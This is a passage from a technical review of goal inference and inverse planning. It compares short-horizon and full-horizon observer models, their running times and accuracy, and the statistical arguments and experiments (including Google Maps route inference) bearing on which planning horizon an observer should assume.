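The ranges come from letting the observers keep between two and 50 words at a time. Guessing and checking came closest to people when it kept only two, and its answers then varied about as much as people's. The differences between the three observers are small, but they are clearer in individual scenarios. When the agent put an *m* on an *f*, people inferred that "make" and "fake" had become less likely than "take", but the guessing observer did not. In another scenario, the word was "chump", but the actions made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, while the exhaustive observer gave it a fair probability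 earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked whether checking is worth the effort. They rewarded each observer for accuracy and subtracted a penalty for the words it considered. The exhaustive observer did worse than the one that guessed and checked, because it tracked many more words. Guessing alone did best only if the penalty for checking a word was large enough. In scenarios where the agent's actions ruled out some of the obvious guesses, people scored higher than every version of the guessing observer, so they apparently find checking worthwhile.

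The study also provides some evidence about how well people expect others to plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried search budgets from 5 to 500 states for the simulated agent. Larger budgets matched people's guesses better, so people seem to have read the agent in this game as someone who plans quite well. The researchers chose a budget of 100 partly to keep the running time reasonable. A search guided by a heuristic fitted slightly worse than one that spread outwards from the current state, which the researchers take as a hint that people may not picture the details of another person's search at all.

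This seems to conflict with the budget of 18 states that fitted best in 2021. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 agent keeps its cost estimates from one search to the next and improves them. The animations also differed. In the word game, some of the agent's early moves were misleading but turned out to help spell the word. The researchers did not include agents that had failed to plan ahead, so assuming a short horizon would have explained little. People may assume competent planning until they see a lasting mistake, but no experiment has tested this by showing the same viewers agents that plan ahead and agents that fail to in the same task.

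### Predicting a beginner's moves

In all of these experiments, viewers had to infer the goal, so their assumptions about planning showed only indirectly. Two other studies add a little. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) found that people rely mainly on an agent's actions and secondly on the timing of those actions. A model that simulates an agent planning as it goes along matched people's judgements well. Once people had seen the agent act, whether it could achieve a goal made little difference to their judgements. This fits the earlier finding that viewers still took the red gem to be the goal after the agent had locked it out of reach. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw one action on a set of building blocks and chose which of two finished structures the agent had in mind, but a single action gives viewers little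 chance to tell a short plan from a long one.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because viewers already knew what each player wanted. In this study, 314 people watched videos of board games between first-time players and predicted the next move. The researchers compared these predictions with those of three models. The first looked one move ahead and judged each move by how well it advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. The second, an expert model, searched about five moves deep, and the third chose moves at random.

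The model that looked one move ahead came closest to people's predictions. On a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), its distance was 0.15 less than the expert model's and 0.09 less than random choice's, so the expert model was further from people's predictions than random choice was. The expert model often gave a high probability to a few strong moves that beginners would find surprising. In other positions, its search showed that the player was certain to lose against perfect play, so it spread its predictions over many moves.

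In another part of the study, 238 people read the rules of new games and estimated how likely each player was to win, which requires some idea of how both players will act. The model that looked one move ahead explained 81 percent of the variation in their estimates, compared with 65 percent for the expert model. Increasing the search depth alone also made the match with people's estimates worse.

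These results support the idea that people expect beginners to plan very little, at least in games of this kind, but they don't show that viewers had worked out how far ahead the players were planning. The viewers were new to the games too, and in 37 of 41 games the model that looked one move ahead also best explained the moves players actually made. The viewers may simply have imagined what they would do themselves. Experienced players watching beginners would provide a better test, since they would have to predict moves they would not make.

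## How much computation the observer saves

An observer that simulates short plans can be much faster than one that computes a complete plan for every goal, but it still has to consider every candidate goal. If a maze has three gems, for example, it has to consider all three. A full-horizon observer only needs to track a probability for each goal, while a short-horizon observer must also consider the agent's current plan and how far the agent searched to find it.

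The number of possible hidden plans grows quickly with each search. In the corridor, a search for the red gem can stop after any of 16 states. If every search could end in 16 ways, three searches in a row could end in 4,096 ways. A full-horizon observer can calculate the posterior exactly once it has worked out its values. A short-horizon observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the possible plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered this intractable in 2020, so their program uses random samples.

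A short-horizon observer saves computation on planning because it evaluates fewer states for each goal and needs shorter plans before the agent's first action. When the agent in the corridor takes its first step, a full-horizon observer must already have planned the ten-step route to the red gem by way of the key, while a short-horizon observer may have planned only as far as the box.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

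The 2020 program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses called particles. Each particle consists of a goal, a plan, and the state the agent would now be in if the guess were right. The speed tests used ten particles per goal, or 30 for a maze with three gems and 200 for a task with 20 possible goals.

With each new observation, the program moves every particle one step along its plan. It runs a new search for a particle only when the simulated agent would replan, so for most observations only a few particles need a new search.

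The program then compares each particle's state with the observed state and multiplies the particle's weight by how well the two match. It assumes that observed positions have random errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a cell. A particle one cell away from the agent therefore keeps exp(−8), or about 1/3,000, as much weight as one in the right place. For true-or-false facts, such as whether one block is on top of another, a mismatch divides the weight by 19. The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight.

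After a few steps, a few particles usually hold most of the weight. The program measures this with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of particles that still have significant weight. When this number falls below a quarter of the total, the program draws a new collection from the old one, choosing each particle with probability proportional to its weight. Good guesses then appear several times in the new collection, and poor ones disappear.

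This step, called resampling, can eliminate a goal that later turns out to be correct. An optional step, called rejuvenation, can bring such goals back. For each particle, the program either tries a different goal, favouring goals that are close to the agent's current state according to the heuristic, or replans from around the point where the particle's path diverged from the agent's. It then decides whether to keep the new version, mainly by comparing how well the new and old versions explain the observations.

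The corridor example shows why an observer might need rejuvenation. Suppose that 4 percent of searches for the red gem lead to the box, as in one of the earlier calculations. With ten particles for the red gem, there is a 66 percent chance that none has a plan to walk to the box, and even with 30 the chance is 29 percent. If every red particle goes left to fetch the key, each is two cells from the agent after the agent's first step right. Their weight falls by a factor of about 80 trillion, which practically rules out the red gem, but the exact calculation still gave it a probability of 0.04 at the box. When the agent turns back, none of the program's particles has a plan that includes that turn.

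Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left rejuvenation out of the speed tests because it is hard to tune and can slow the program down. But they say it is necessary for highly imperfect and failed plans. In the animations where the program recovered from a detour or recognised the goal of a failed plan, it used rejuvenation and 30 particles per goal. The running times below are for a version without rejuvenation that used 10 particles per goal.

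### What the cost depends on

For a full-horizon observer that uses value iteration, the amount of work is roughly:

goals × states × sweeps

For Sequential Inverse Plan Search, it is roughly:

particles × searches per particle × search budget

In the corridor, value iteration and the short-horizon observer's first round of searches take about the same amount of computation. For the yellow gem, value iteration updates nine cells in each of eight sweeps, which makes 72 updates. For the red gem, it updates 18 states in each of 15 sweeps, which adds 270 updates, for a total of 342. The values for the red gem take 15 sweeps to settle because an agent at the right-hand end without the key is 15 steps from its goal. In its first round of searches, a short-horizon observer with ten particles per goal examines at most about 6 states per particle for the yellow gem and 16 for the red one, or 220 in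 all.

The gap widens in larger worlds because the work in a round of short searches doesn't depend on the number of states. Each additional key that an agent may or may not have picked up can double the number of states in a maze, and value iteration has to update all of them. With ten particles per goal and an average budget of 38, a round of short searches examines at most about 380 states per goal on average, however large the maze is. The short-horizon observer's work grows with the length of the agent's path, because the program has to extend plans that run out, and with the number of goals, as it does for value iteration.

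### The 2020 running times

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed their program on four tasks. In the first, a taxi takes a passenger to one of three places in a grid with 125 states. The gem maze has three goals and about 100,000 states, and a block-stacking task has five possible words and about the same number of states. In the last task, an intruder attacks up to ten computer servers, with 20 possible goals, such as stealing data, and about 10³⁰ states. Some agents followed optimal plans. The others followed imperfect plans from the short-horizon model, with the same settings the observer assumed.

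The researchers compared the program with two full-horizon observers that use value iteration. Sweeping through every state would have taken too long in most of the tasks, so the first observer updated states at random, with a limit of 250,000 updates (10,000 for the taxi). The second, which they call the oracle, updated only states that appear in the test agents' paths. An observer couldn't do this in practice because it would need the paths before the agents took them.

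The table shows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' published results. The seconds per step include the planning time before the first action, spread over the whole path. The last column shows how often the observer ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point of the path.

| Task | Observer | States visited | Average seconds per step | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Short-horizon | 1,429 | 2.55 | 67% |
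| | Value iteration | 10,000 | 0.16 | 92% |
| | Oracle | 2,500 | 0.12 | 86% |
| Gem maze | Short-horizon | 2,099 | 0.86 | 74% |
| | Value iteration | 250,000 | 154 | 33% |
| | Oracle | 10,000 | 7.01 | 80% |
| Block stacking | Short-horizon | 2,506 | 4.15 | 91% |
| | Value iteration | 250,000 | 63.6 | 56% |
| | Oracle | 10,000 | 2.12 | 96% |
| Intrusion | Short-horizon | 13,321 | 28.0 | 87% |
| | Value iteration | 250,000 | 1,069 | 5% |
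| | Oracle | 10,000 | 6.00 | 100% |

In the gem maze, the short-horizon observer was about 180 times faster than the one using value iteration. Value iteration did no better than guessing because its 250,000 random updates gave each of the 100,000 states only two or three on average. The agents' paths were roughly 20 steps long, and information about the gem moves back one step only when the program updates a state after updating the next one on the route. That information almost never reached the agent, so the observer using value iteration gave each gem a probability of one third throughout. In the intrusion task, the 5 percent is also what an observer would get by guessing among 20 goals.

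Short searches save little computation when a world has only a few hundred states. In the taxi task, which has 125 states, value iteration was 16 times faster than the short-horizon observer, because 10,000 updates are enough to update each state 80 times. The short-horizon observer made 1,429 state visits, so it must have examined many states repeatedly. It was more accurate than value iteration halfway along the path (56 percent against 42 percent) but less accurate later.

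The oracle was faster than the short-horizon observer in every task except the gem maze, and it ranked the true goal first more often in all four. But it was less confident: in block stacking, for example, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.45, compared with 0.90 for the short-horizon observer. Its speed suggests that looking all the way to the goal doesn't necessarily take much computation. Most of the computation in value iteration is for states that no agent in the test reached.

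The times in seconds are only a rough guide because the two kinds of observer ran on different computers and in different languages (Julia for the short-horizon observer and Python for value iteration). The number of states visited avoids this problem, but the figure of 250,000 updates is a limit the researchers set, not the number value iteration needed to finish. They report that a million updates made little difference. It is unclear why the value-iteration observer did poorly at block stacking, because the paper says in one place that 250,000 updates were enough for that task and in another that value iteration finished only in the taxi task.

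### Full-horizon observers that search

A full-horizon observer doesn't have to use value iteration. The program in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, for example, uses A* to find the cost of the best plan only for the states and actions that come up while it interprets the agent's behaviour. It never evaluates parts of the maze that are irrelevant to these plans.

The supplement to the 2020 paper tests a full-horizon observer of this kind, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's method. At every step, the observer runs A* for each goal to find the best plan from the agent's current state. It adds the actions already taken to this plan and compares the total with the best plan from the start. At the box in the corridor, this gives the same answer as the step-by-step calculation.

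This comparison is fairer because both observers ran on the same computer with the same planning software. The table shows the results for the agents with imperfect plans. The last two columns again refer to the point three quarters of the way along the path.

| Task | States, short-horizon | States, full-horizon A* | Seconds per step, short-horizon | Seconds per step, full-horizon A* | Ranked first, short-horizon | Ranked first, full-horizon A* |
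|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 1,530 | 8,840 | 2.29 | 7.74 | 67% | 100% |
| Gem maze | 2,100 | 6,150 | 0.87 | 3.11 | 70% | 83% |
| Block stacking | 2,570 | 5,660 | 4.41 | 38.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Intrusion | 12,900 | 51,900 | 26.6 | 330 | 80% | 100% |

The short-horizon observer was still faster in every task, but only by a factor of 3 to 12. It ranked the true goal first less often, even though the agents planned exactly as it assumed. But halfway along the path in the gem maze, it ranked the true gem first slightly more often (75 percent against 70) and gave that gem a higher average probability (0.51 against 0.38).

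The short-horizon observer's errors in the intrusion task seem to come from sampling. Halfway along the path, the true goal had an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. This would happen if the probability were close to 1 in four fifths of cases and close to 0 in the rest. The program had apparently lost every particle for the true goal in about a fifth of cases, and it couldn't recover them without rejuvenation. More particles would presumably make such losses rarer, but would also take more time.

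These figures don't measure performance on failed plans, because most of the tasks don't allow an agent to put its goal permanently out of reach. In two animations of the gem maze where the agent did this, the A* observer failed to identify the agent's goal. In one it ended up equally unsure about all three gems, and in the other it chose the only gem the agent could still reach.

In the intrusion task, the short-horizon observer saved time only after the first action. Before that action, it needed 400 seconds, compared with 281 for the A* observer. Its plans were shorter, but it needed ten for each of the 20 goals, while the A* observer needed one. After that, it took about 4 seconds for each further step, compared with 332 for the A* observer, because it kept its plans from one step to the next.

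The A* observer starts a new search for every goal at every step, which is often unnecessary. If the agent takes the next action in the best plan for a goal, the remaining cost of reaching that goal is the earlier cost minus the cost of that action. The observer needs a new search only when the agent departs from the plan, and even then it can reuse much of the previous search.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an observer that reuses its searches in this way. It applies the Boltzmann rule to the exact distance to the goal, so it has a full horizon, but it runs A* backwards from the goal towards the agent. The distances it finds are measured to the goal, so they remain valid when the agent moves. In the corridor, a program working backwards from the yellow gem could find the right values for all nine cells by visiting each once, whereas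 value iteration needs 72 updates.

Chandra and colleagues studied a slightly different problem, in which the observer sees only one snapshot of the agent and doesn't know where the agent came from. An earlier program by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated whole journeys and discarded those that didn't pass through the snapshot's location. It needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal in a grid with fewer than 49 states. Chandra and colleagues start at the snapshot and trace possible journeys backwards, much as graphics programs trace light from the camera back to the lamps. They report results of similar quality with ten samples per goal, which is 30,000 times fewer.

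That comparison counts samples rather than seconds, and the factor doesn't apply to an observer who watches every step. Still, the factor is much larger than any saving in the 2020 tests, and none of it comes from a shorter planning horizon. Chandra and colleagues argue that adding obviously irrelevant states to a problem shouldn't make it harder. Such states do add work for value iteration, but a full-horizon observer with a well-directed search can avoid that work.

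### How much the short horizon contributes

The numbers of states visited roughly show how much each change contributes. In the gem maze, replacing value iteration with A* reduces the number from 250,000 to about 6,000, a factor of about 40. Shortening the A* observer's horizon reduces it further, to 2,100, a factor of about 3. In the intrusion task, the two factors are about 5 and 4. The factor of 5 is probably much too small, because the intrusion task has 10³⁰ states and value iteration would have needed far more than 250,000 updates to finish.

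The second factor isn't entirely due to the short horizon either, because the short-horizon observer also keeps its plans and the A* observer does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't test a full-horizon observer that reuses its searches. That test would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from shorter plans. Such an observer might be much closer in speed to the short-horizon one.

It is also hard to tell how much the heuristic contributes. Both A* and the short searches depend on one, but value iteration does not. In the gem maze and the taxi task, the short-horizon observer used the distance heuristic that ignores walls. In the other two tasks, it used a general-purpose estimate that planning programs calculate from a simplified version of the problem, in which actions never undo anything.

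How much computation a short horizon saves depends on how good this estimate is. Suppose every distance in the corridor is ten times as long and the heuristic ignores locks. To find the whole route to the red gem, A* examines 151 of the 162 states, because the heuristic keeps directing it towards the box. A search with the average budget stops after 38 states. If the heuristic accounted for the lock, A* would go almost straight to the key and back, and stopping early would save less. A short horizon saves the most computation when the heuristic is misleading, which is also when short plans are most likely to go wrong.

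Once value iteration has calculated the values for a maze and a set of goals, the program can reuse them for every agent in that maze, wherever the agent starts. These tests don't show that advantage. In the block-stacking task, value iteration took 687 seconds initially and then about 3 seconds per agent, while the short-horizon observer took about 47 seconds per agent. Ignoring the difference in computers, value iteration would therefore take less time overall after about 16 agents, but its answers in this task were much less accurate.

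Someone who watches many visitors in the same building could save computation by calculating the values once and reusing them, if there are few enough states to finish the calculation. This doesn't help an observer who sees each place only once. Chandra and colleagues also consider value iteration an implausible theory of how people think, but that doesn't show that people imagine only short plans.

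### Later running times

The 2024 revision of the short-horizon model removed the hidden plans. In their word-game study, which uses this version, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the cost of exact inference as proportional to:

goals × search budget × steps

With a fixed budget, the number of goals becomes the main problem. Updating the cost estimates once for all 807 words in the largest scenario, with a budget of 100 states each, means examining up to 80,700 states.

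The researchers timed several observers on one laptop, all but the last with a budget of 100. They used two kinds of search. The fast one spreads outwards from the current state and updates the estimates at every second step, while the slower one uses A* at every step. Accuracy here is the average probability that the observer assigned to the true word.

| Observer | Words kept at a time | Seconds per action | Accuracy |
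|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive, fast search | All | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Exhaustive, A* | All | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Guessing and checking, fast search | 2 to 50 | 0.08 to 0.95 | 0.171 to 0.178 |
| Guessing and checking, A* | 2 to 50 | 0.32 to 4.73 | 0.186 to 0.204 |
| Guessing only | 2 to 50 | 0.003 or less | 0.139 to 0.147 |

Guessing and checking was between 8 and about 120 times faster than checking every word. Both observers used the same search budget, so the planning horizon can't explain the difference. The saving came from considering fewer goals, which the 2020 program did not attempt. Accuracy did not fall, perhaps because the guesses are more likely to be words that complete the letters already in place.

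Keeping very few words makes the observer erratic, however. With two words and the fast search, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218, which is larger than its average. With 50 words, the standard deviation was 0.049. New guesses also add work, because the observer must check a word it thinks of at the tenth action against the nine earlier actions. In the worst case, the total work grows with the square of the number of actions, but reusing earlier results keeps it close to proportional to the number of actions in practice.

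In the word game, accuracy generally rose with the search budget, because longer searches gave better estimates of which actions made sense for each word. Running A* at every step was more accurate than the fast search at any budget, but took two to five times as long when budgets were small.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistance program from the same year also has to handle the joint actions of a person and a helper. If each has five possible actions, there are 25 combinations at every state. The program assumes that the two take turns, so it considers only five actions at a time, without ruling out the best joint plan. It still checks every candidate goal, which was practical with four gems or up to 12 household tasks. The researchers expect this approach to stop working when there are many more goals, plans and possible instructions, and suggest sampling the most likely combinations instead.

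## Choosing a short horizon for the observer's own sake

An observer can gain from assuming a short horizon even when the agent plans all the way to the goal. In a simple example, a navigation test by MacGlashan and Littman, a program watched four optimal routes across a grid, estimated a reward function from them, and then had to find its own way to the goal. The researchers tried four planning horizons, starting the program from two new places and then from a familiar place with the goal moved. The table shows how many obstacles the program hit.

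| Steps ahead | First new start | Second new start | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never arrived | Never arrived | Never arrived | 0.40 s |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

With a horizon of six steps, the program always reached the goal, and training took about a fifth as long as with a horizon of 45. It succeeded because it had learned a reward that rises towards the goal, so its success doesn't suggest that the expert was short-sighted. In this test the observer gave up some accuracy to save time, but a short horizon may make an observer more accurate.

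### Longer horizons allow more policies

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a short horizon protects the observer from overfitting, that is, from choosing an explanation that fits the few observed actions but predicts others badly. When the observer assumes a longer horizon, more policies could be optimal for some reward function, and the observer has to choose among them using the same few observations.

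A small example shows how the number grows. Three rooms, A, B and C, stand in a row. An agent earns between 1 and 3 coins for each turn it stays in a room, depending on the room. Moving to the next room takes a turn and earns nothing. The agent knows the rates, but the observer does not.

| Turns the agent looks ahead | Possible policies | Policies left once the agent has moved from A to B |
|---|---|---|
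| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 8 | 3 |

An agent that looks one turn ahead never moves, and one that looks two turns ahead moves only if the next room's reward is more than twice the current room's. No room's reward is more than three times another's, so an agent that looks two turns ahead never has reason to move twice in the same direction. An observer who assumes two turns therefore concludes from a single move that the agent will stay in B. An observer who assumes three turns needs another observation to find out whether the agent will go on to C. The first observer learns more from the same data if the agent does look two turns ahead, but is wrong if the agent looks further and C has the highest reward.

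In larger worlds the difference can be enormous. Xu and colleagues assume that one action in each state brings the highest immediate reward. An agent that cares only about immediate rewards then has one possible policy. For an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, they construct a world where the number of possible policies is at least:

(actions − 1)^(states − 1) × states

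With 100 states and nine actions, this is about 2.5 × 10⁹¹.

### The two sources of error

Xu and colleagues use "horizon" and "discount factor" interchangeably, but their theorem is about discounting. With a discount factor of γ, the weights of all future rewards add up to L = 1 / (1 − γ), which serves as a rough measure of how many steps matter. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an L of 10, and 0.99 gives 100. In terms of L, the theorem is:

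loss ≤ R × [(L₀ − L) + 2 × L² × √(ln(S × P / δ) / (2 × N))]

The loss is how much worse a program acting on the observer's estimate would do than the agent, by the agent's own standards. L₀ is the agent's true horizon, and L is the horizon the observer assumes, which is at most L₀. R is the largest reward available in one step, S is the number of states, P is the number of policies possible at the assumed horizon, and N is the number of observed actions. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

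The first term, L₀ − L, shrinks to zero as the assumed horizon approaches the true one. The second term grows with the assumed horizon, because both L² and P increase, and it shrinks as the observer collects more data. To see how they combine, suppose that R is 1, L₀ is 100, and everything that multiplies L² comes to 0.05 when data are scarce and 0.005 when they are plentiful. (Holding these numbers fixed ignores the growth of P, which would count further against long horizons.)

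| Assumed horizon L | Limit on the loss, scarce data | Limit on the loss, plentiful data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.05 | 99.005 |
| 10 | 95 | 90.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 50 |

With scarce data, the intermediate horizon has the lowest limit. With plentiful data, the true horizon does.

These limits are too loose to help anyone pick a horizon. The agent can earn at most 100 in this example, so a limit of 95 rules out very little and a limit of 500 rules out nothing. Even the "scarce" column would require about 170,000 observed actions in a world with 100 states and 2.5 × 10⁹¹ policies (with δ at 0.05). Yet 100 well-chosen observations would reveal the agent's whole policy, because the theorem assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same state.

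The proof also has problems. In the appendix, N multiplies the logarithm instead of dividing it, so the second term would grow as the observer collected more data, and the appendix's explanation doesn't resolve the contradiction. The proof also measures the observer's error by counting actions that are in its estimate of the agent's policy but that the agent would never take. An estimate copied from an agent that never varies contains no such actions. The observer's real difficulty is with states where it has not seen the agent act, which this measure leaves out. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

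### Four tests with far-sighted agents

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of grid. In each, the agent had nine actions, and a tenth of its moves were random.

| Task | Squares | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of four goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of six goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of ten objects, depending on its colour |
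| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near the second colour alone |

The researchers used two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning. The first uses linear programming to find rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives. The second, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, looks for rewards that lead a simulated agent to the same kinds of squares as the real one. The agent's true discount factor was 0.99 for the first method, and its true horizon was 20 steps for the second. The researchers scored each estimate by counting the squares where the resulting policy's action differed from the agent's.

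With both methods, the best horizon to assume was shorter than the agent's own in all four tasks and for every amount of data. When data were limited, errors usually fell at first as the assumed horizon grew, then rose sharply.

In the experiments, the best horizon was long when data were very scarce, fell when there was a moderate amount, and rose again as data increased further. This conflicts with the theorem, which suggests that observers with the least data should assume the shortest horizon. Xu and colleagues explain that an observer with hardly any data gets most squares wrong anyway, and a long horizon at least lets it extend what it has learned to nearby squares.

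Some details of the tests may have favoured short horizons. The linear-programming method assumed that nothing followed a square where it had no data on the agent's action, and the further ahead it calculated, the more often it would reach such squares. For the maximum-entropy method, the researchers collected new routes for each horizon and kept the total number of observed steps the same. A hundred steps could be five 20-step routes for a long horizon or twenty 5-step routes for a short one, so observers with short horizons saw the agent start from more places.

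An observer who doesn't know the agent's horizon can choose one by cross-validation. In ten environments per task, Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the observed actions and estimated the rewards from the rest, once for each of 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99. They kept the discount factor that best predicted the actions they had set aside. The horizon chosen this way led to fewer errors than the true horizon, and almost as few as the horizon chosen by a program that could check its predictions on every square.

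This procedure finds the horizon that predicts best, which may not be the agent's own. Every agent in these tests used the long horizon, so treating the chosen value as the agent's horizon would have made them all seem more short-sighted than they were. The same caution applies to studies that estimate people's rewards and horizons from the same actions, as Kim and colleagues did with road crossing. The caution matters less for puzzles where the researchers already know the goal.

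### Route planning in Google Maps

The largest test of an adjustable horizon is in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023). The observer is given each traveller's destination and has to infer what travellers care about on the way, such as time, distance and the type of road, so that the app can suggest routes they would choose. The road network has about 200 million states, one for each road segment, and the researchers trained their programs on 110 million trips. An average drive covered 99.5 segments.

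Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines a model of the traveller that needs a lot of computation with one that needs little. It starts with provisional rewards and uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, to find the best route to the destination from every segment. It then works backwards H times from the values of these routes, each time considering every way to continue from a segment, not only the best one. This produces a policy that gives a probability for each turn. The simulated traveller follows this policy for H steps and then takes the best route for the rest of the trip. Finally, the program compares the simulated trips with the real ones and adjusts the rewards.

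A simple fork shows what H does. The left branch leads to one route with a cost of 10. The right branch soon forks again into two routes, each with a total cost of 10. With H = 1, the traveller compares only the best route on each side and turns right with probability 0.5. If H is large enough to include the second fork, the traveller turns right with probability 2/3, because two of the three equally good routes are on that side. If the second fork is 50 segments away, the probability of turning right is still 0.5 with H = 10.

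At three settings, the method becomes an older one:

| H | Older method | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning | Takes the best route |
| 1 | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Applies the Boltzmann rule to each turn, assuming the best route afterwards |
| Infinite | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes |

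The middle row is the full-horizon observer from the earlier sections. Every version of the method plans all the way to the destination, and H determines only how far ahead the traveller considers alternatives to the best route, so H is not a planning horizon in the sense used in those sections. In the corridor, an agent that wanted the red gem would go left for the key even with H = 0, whereas MacGlashan and Littman's planner with a short horizon would not.

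### What the horizon added

Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine cities. Accuracy is the share of trips for which the suggested route matched the traveller's exactly. The table gives the results with the most detailed reward model, which has a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Method | H | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0 | 0.4682 | 0.5220 |
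| Bayesian | 1 | 0.4988 | 0.5546 |
| Receding horizon | Best of 2, 10 and 100 | 0.5030 | 0.5564 |
| Maximum entropy | Infinite | 0.5007 | 0.5490 |

For driving, the gap between the receding-horizon method and maximum entropy is 0.0023, or about 830 of the 360,000 test trips. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time (p = 0.051). For two-wheelers, the gap to the next-best method has a p-value of 0.122. Barnes and colleagues call both results significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They point out that their calculation is probably too cautious, because all the methods were tested on the same trips. They found no significant improvement on a second measure, the overlap between suggested and actual routes.

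The time savings were larger. Training with an H of 10 gave the most accurate routes and was 70 percent faster than the original maximum-entropy method. Some of that saving came from starting the calculation with the best routes, which made the maximum-entropy method itself 16 percent faster with no loss of accuracy.

The horizon contributed only a small part of the improvement in routes. In the nine cities, the earlier hand-tuned system matched 42.7 percent of drives. Maximum entropy raised this by 7.3 percentage points, and the receding horizon by 7.6. The reward model mattered far more. With simple linear rewards, the receding-horizon method matched only 45.5 percent of drives.

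Barnes and colleagues suggest that an H of 10 may have worked best because people consider many routes nearby and only approximate the rest. That is possible, but an H of 10 may also have done better simply because it was easier to train. Maximum entropy gives some probability to every route, however long. If each segment leads to two others, every extra segment doubles the number of routes. When the penalty per segment is very small, the number of routes grows with length faster than the probability of each one shrinks, and the calculation breaks down. The researchers saw training errors jump in such cases and had to choose their settings carefully to avoid this. The problem doesn't arise with a finite H.

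### When a short horizon stops helping

The statistical advantage of a short horizon should shrink as data accumulate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the best horizon got longer again with the largest amounts of data, but it never reached the agent's own. With plenty of data, the linear-programming method made few errors even at very short horizons, because it could copy the agent's action in each state. The horizon therefore hardly matters when the observer has plenty of data and only has to predict what the agent does in states already seen.

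The advantage should also be small when the observer has few explanations to choose from. In the corridor, the observer compares two gems whatever horizon it assumes, so a shorter horizon doesn't narrow the choice. The overfitting argument applies to observers who estimate a reward for every state, or for many features of the states. It gives little reason to assume a short horizon when the observer only has to pick the right goal from a short list.

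Saving time is a reason to shorten the horizon only if planning takes a lot of computation. It takes little in small worlds or on roads, where Dijkstra's algorithm can search far ahead quickly. A learned estimate can also replace a long search. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a program on four recorded drives by a simulated car. Its planner searched at most 3 metres ahead and used an estimate learned from practice for the rest. The program could reach goals up to 15 times as far away as its planner searched. The main comparison was with a program that did no planning while driving, so the result shows that a short search can be enough, but not that it is better than a long one.

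Some methods shorten the horizon mainly to make large problems manageable. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, match an agent's behaviour one short stretch at a time and join the results into a single estimate of its cost function. This helps with complicated or noisy systems, whether or not the agent itself plans in short stretches.

Assuming a short horizon can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal when an action's purpose lies beyond that horizon. Suppose the agent in the corridor wants the red gem and goes straight for the key, and the observer assumes that the agent looks only six steps ahead. The gem is ten steps away by that route, so the observer can explain the walk only by assigning a reward to the key or to the cells on the way to it. This predicts the agent's first three steps perfectly. But if someone leaves the box unlocked the next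 day, this observer will still expect the agent to fetch the key, while an observer who knows that the agent wants the gem will expect it to walk straight to the box.

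## Telling a short horizon from a different goal

Someone leaves a station hungry and buys a sandwich from the first kiosk, although there is a better café around the corner. They may like the kiosk's sandwiches more. They may have a short planning horizon and have taken the first acceptable food without thinking further ahead. They may be new in town and not know about the café. Or they may have considered the café and preferred a worse sandwich now to a better one in ten minutes.

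An observer who sees only the purchase can't tell which of these explanations is right, but they imply different things about what the person would do or say if circumstances changed.

| Reason for buying at the kiosk | If the café were next to the kiosk | If someone mentioned the café | If asked whether there is a café nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the kiosk | Kiosk | Kiosk | "Yes" |
| Didn't think that far ahead | Café | Café | "Yes" |
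| Doesn't know about the café | Café | Café | "No" |
| Doesn't want to wait | Café | Kiosk | "Yes" |

Real people may have several of these reasons at once. Even when they have only one, the observer needs either to see the person in more than one of these situations or to assume something about how the person plans.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. It treats behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer can see the policy at best, and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Three of these pairs can be built for any behaviour at all:

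- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the reverse of the one above.
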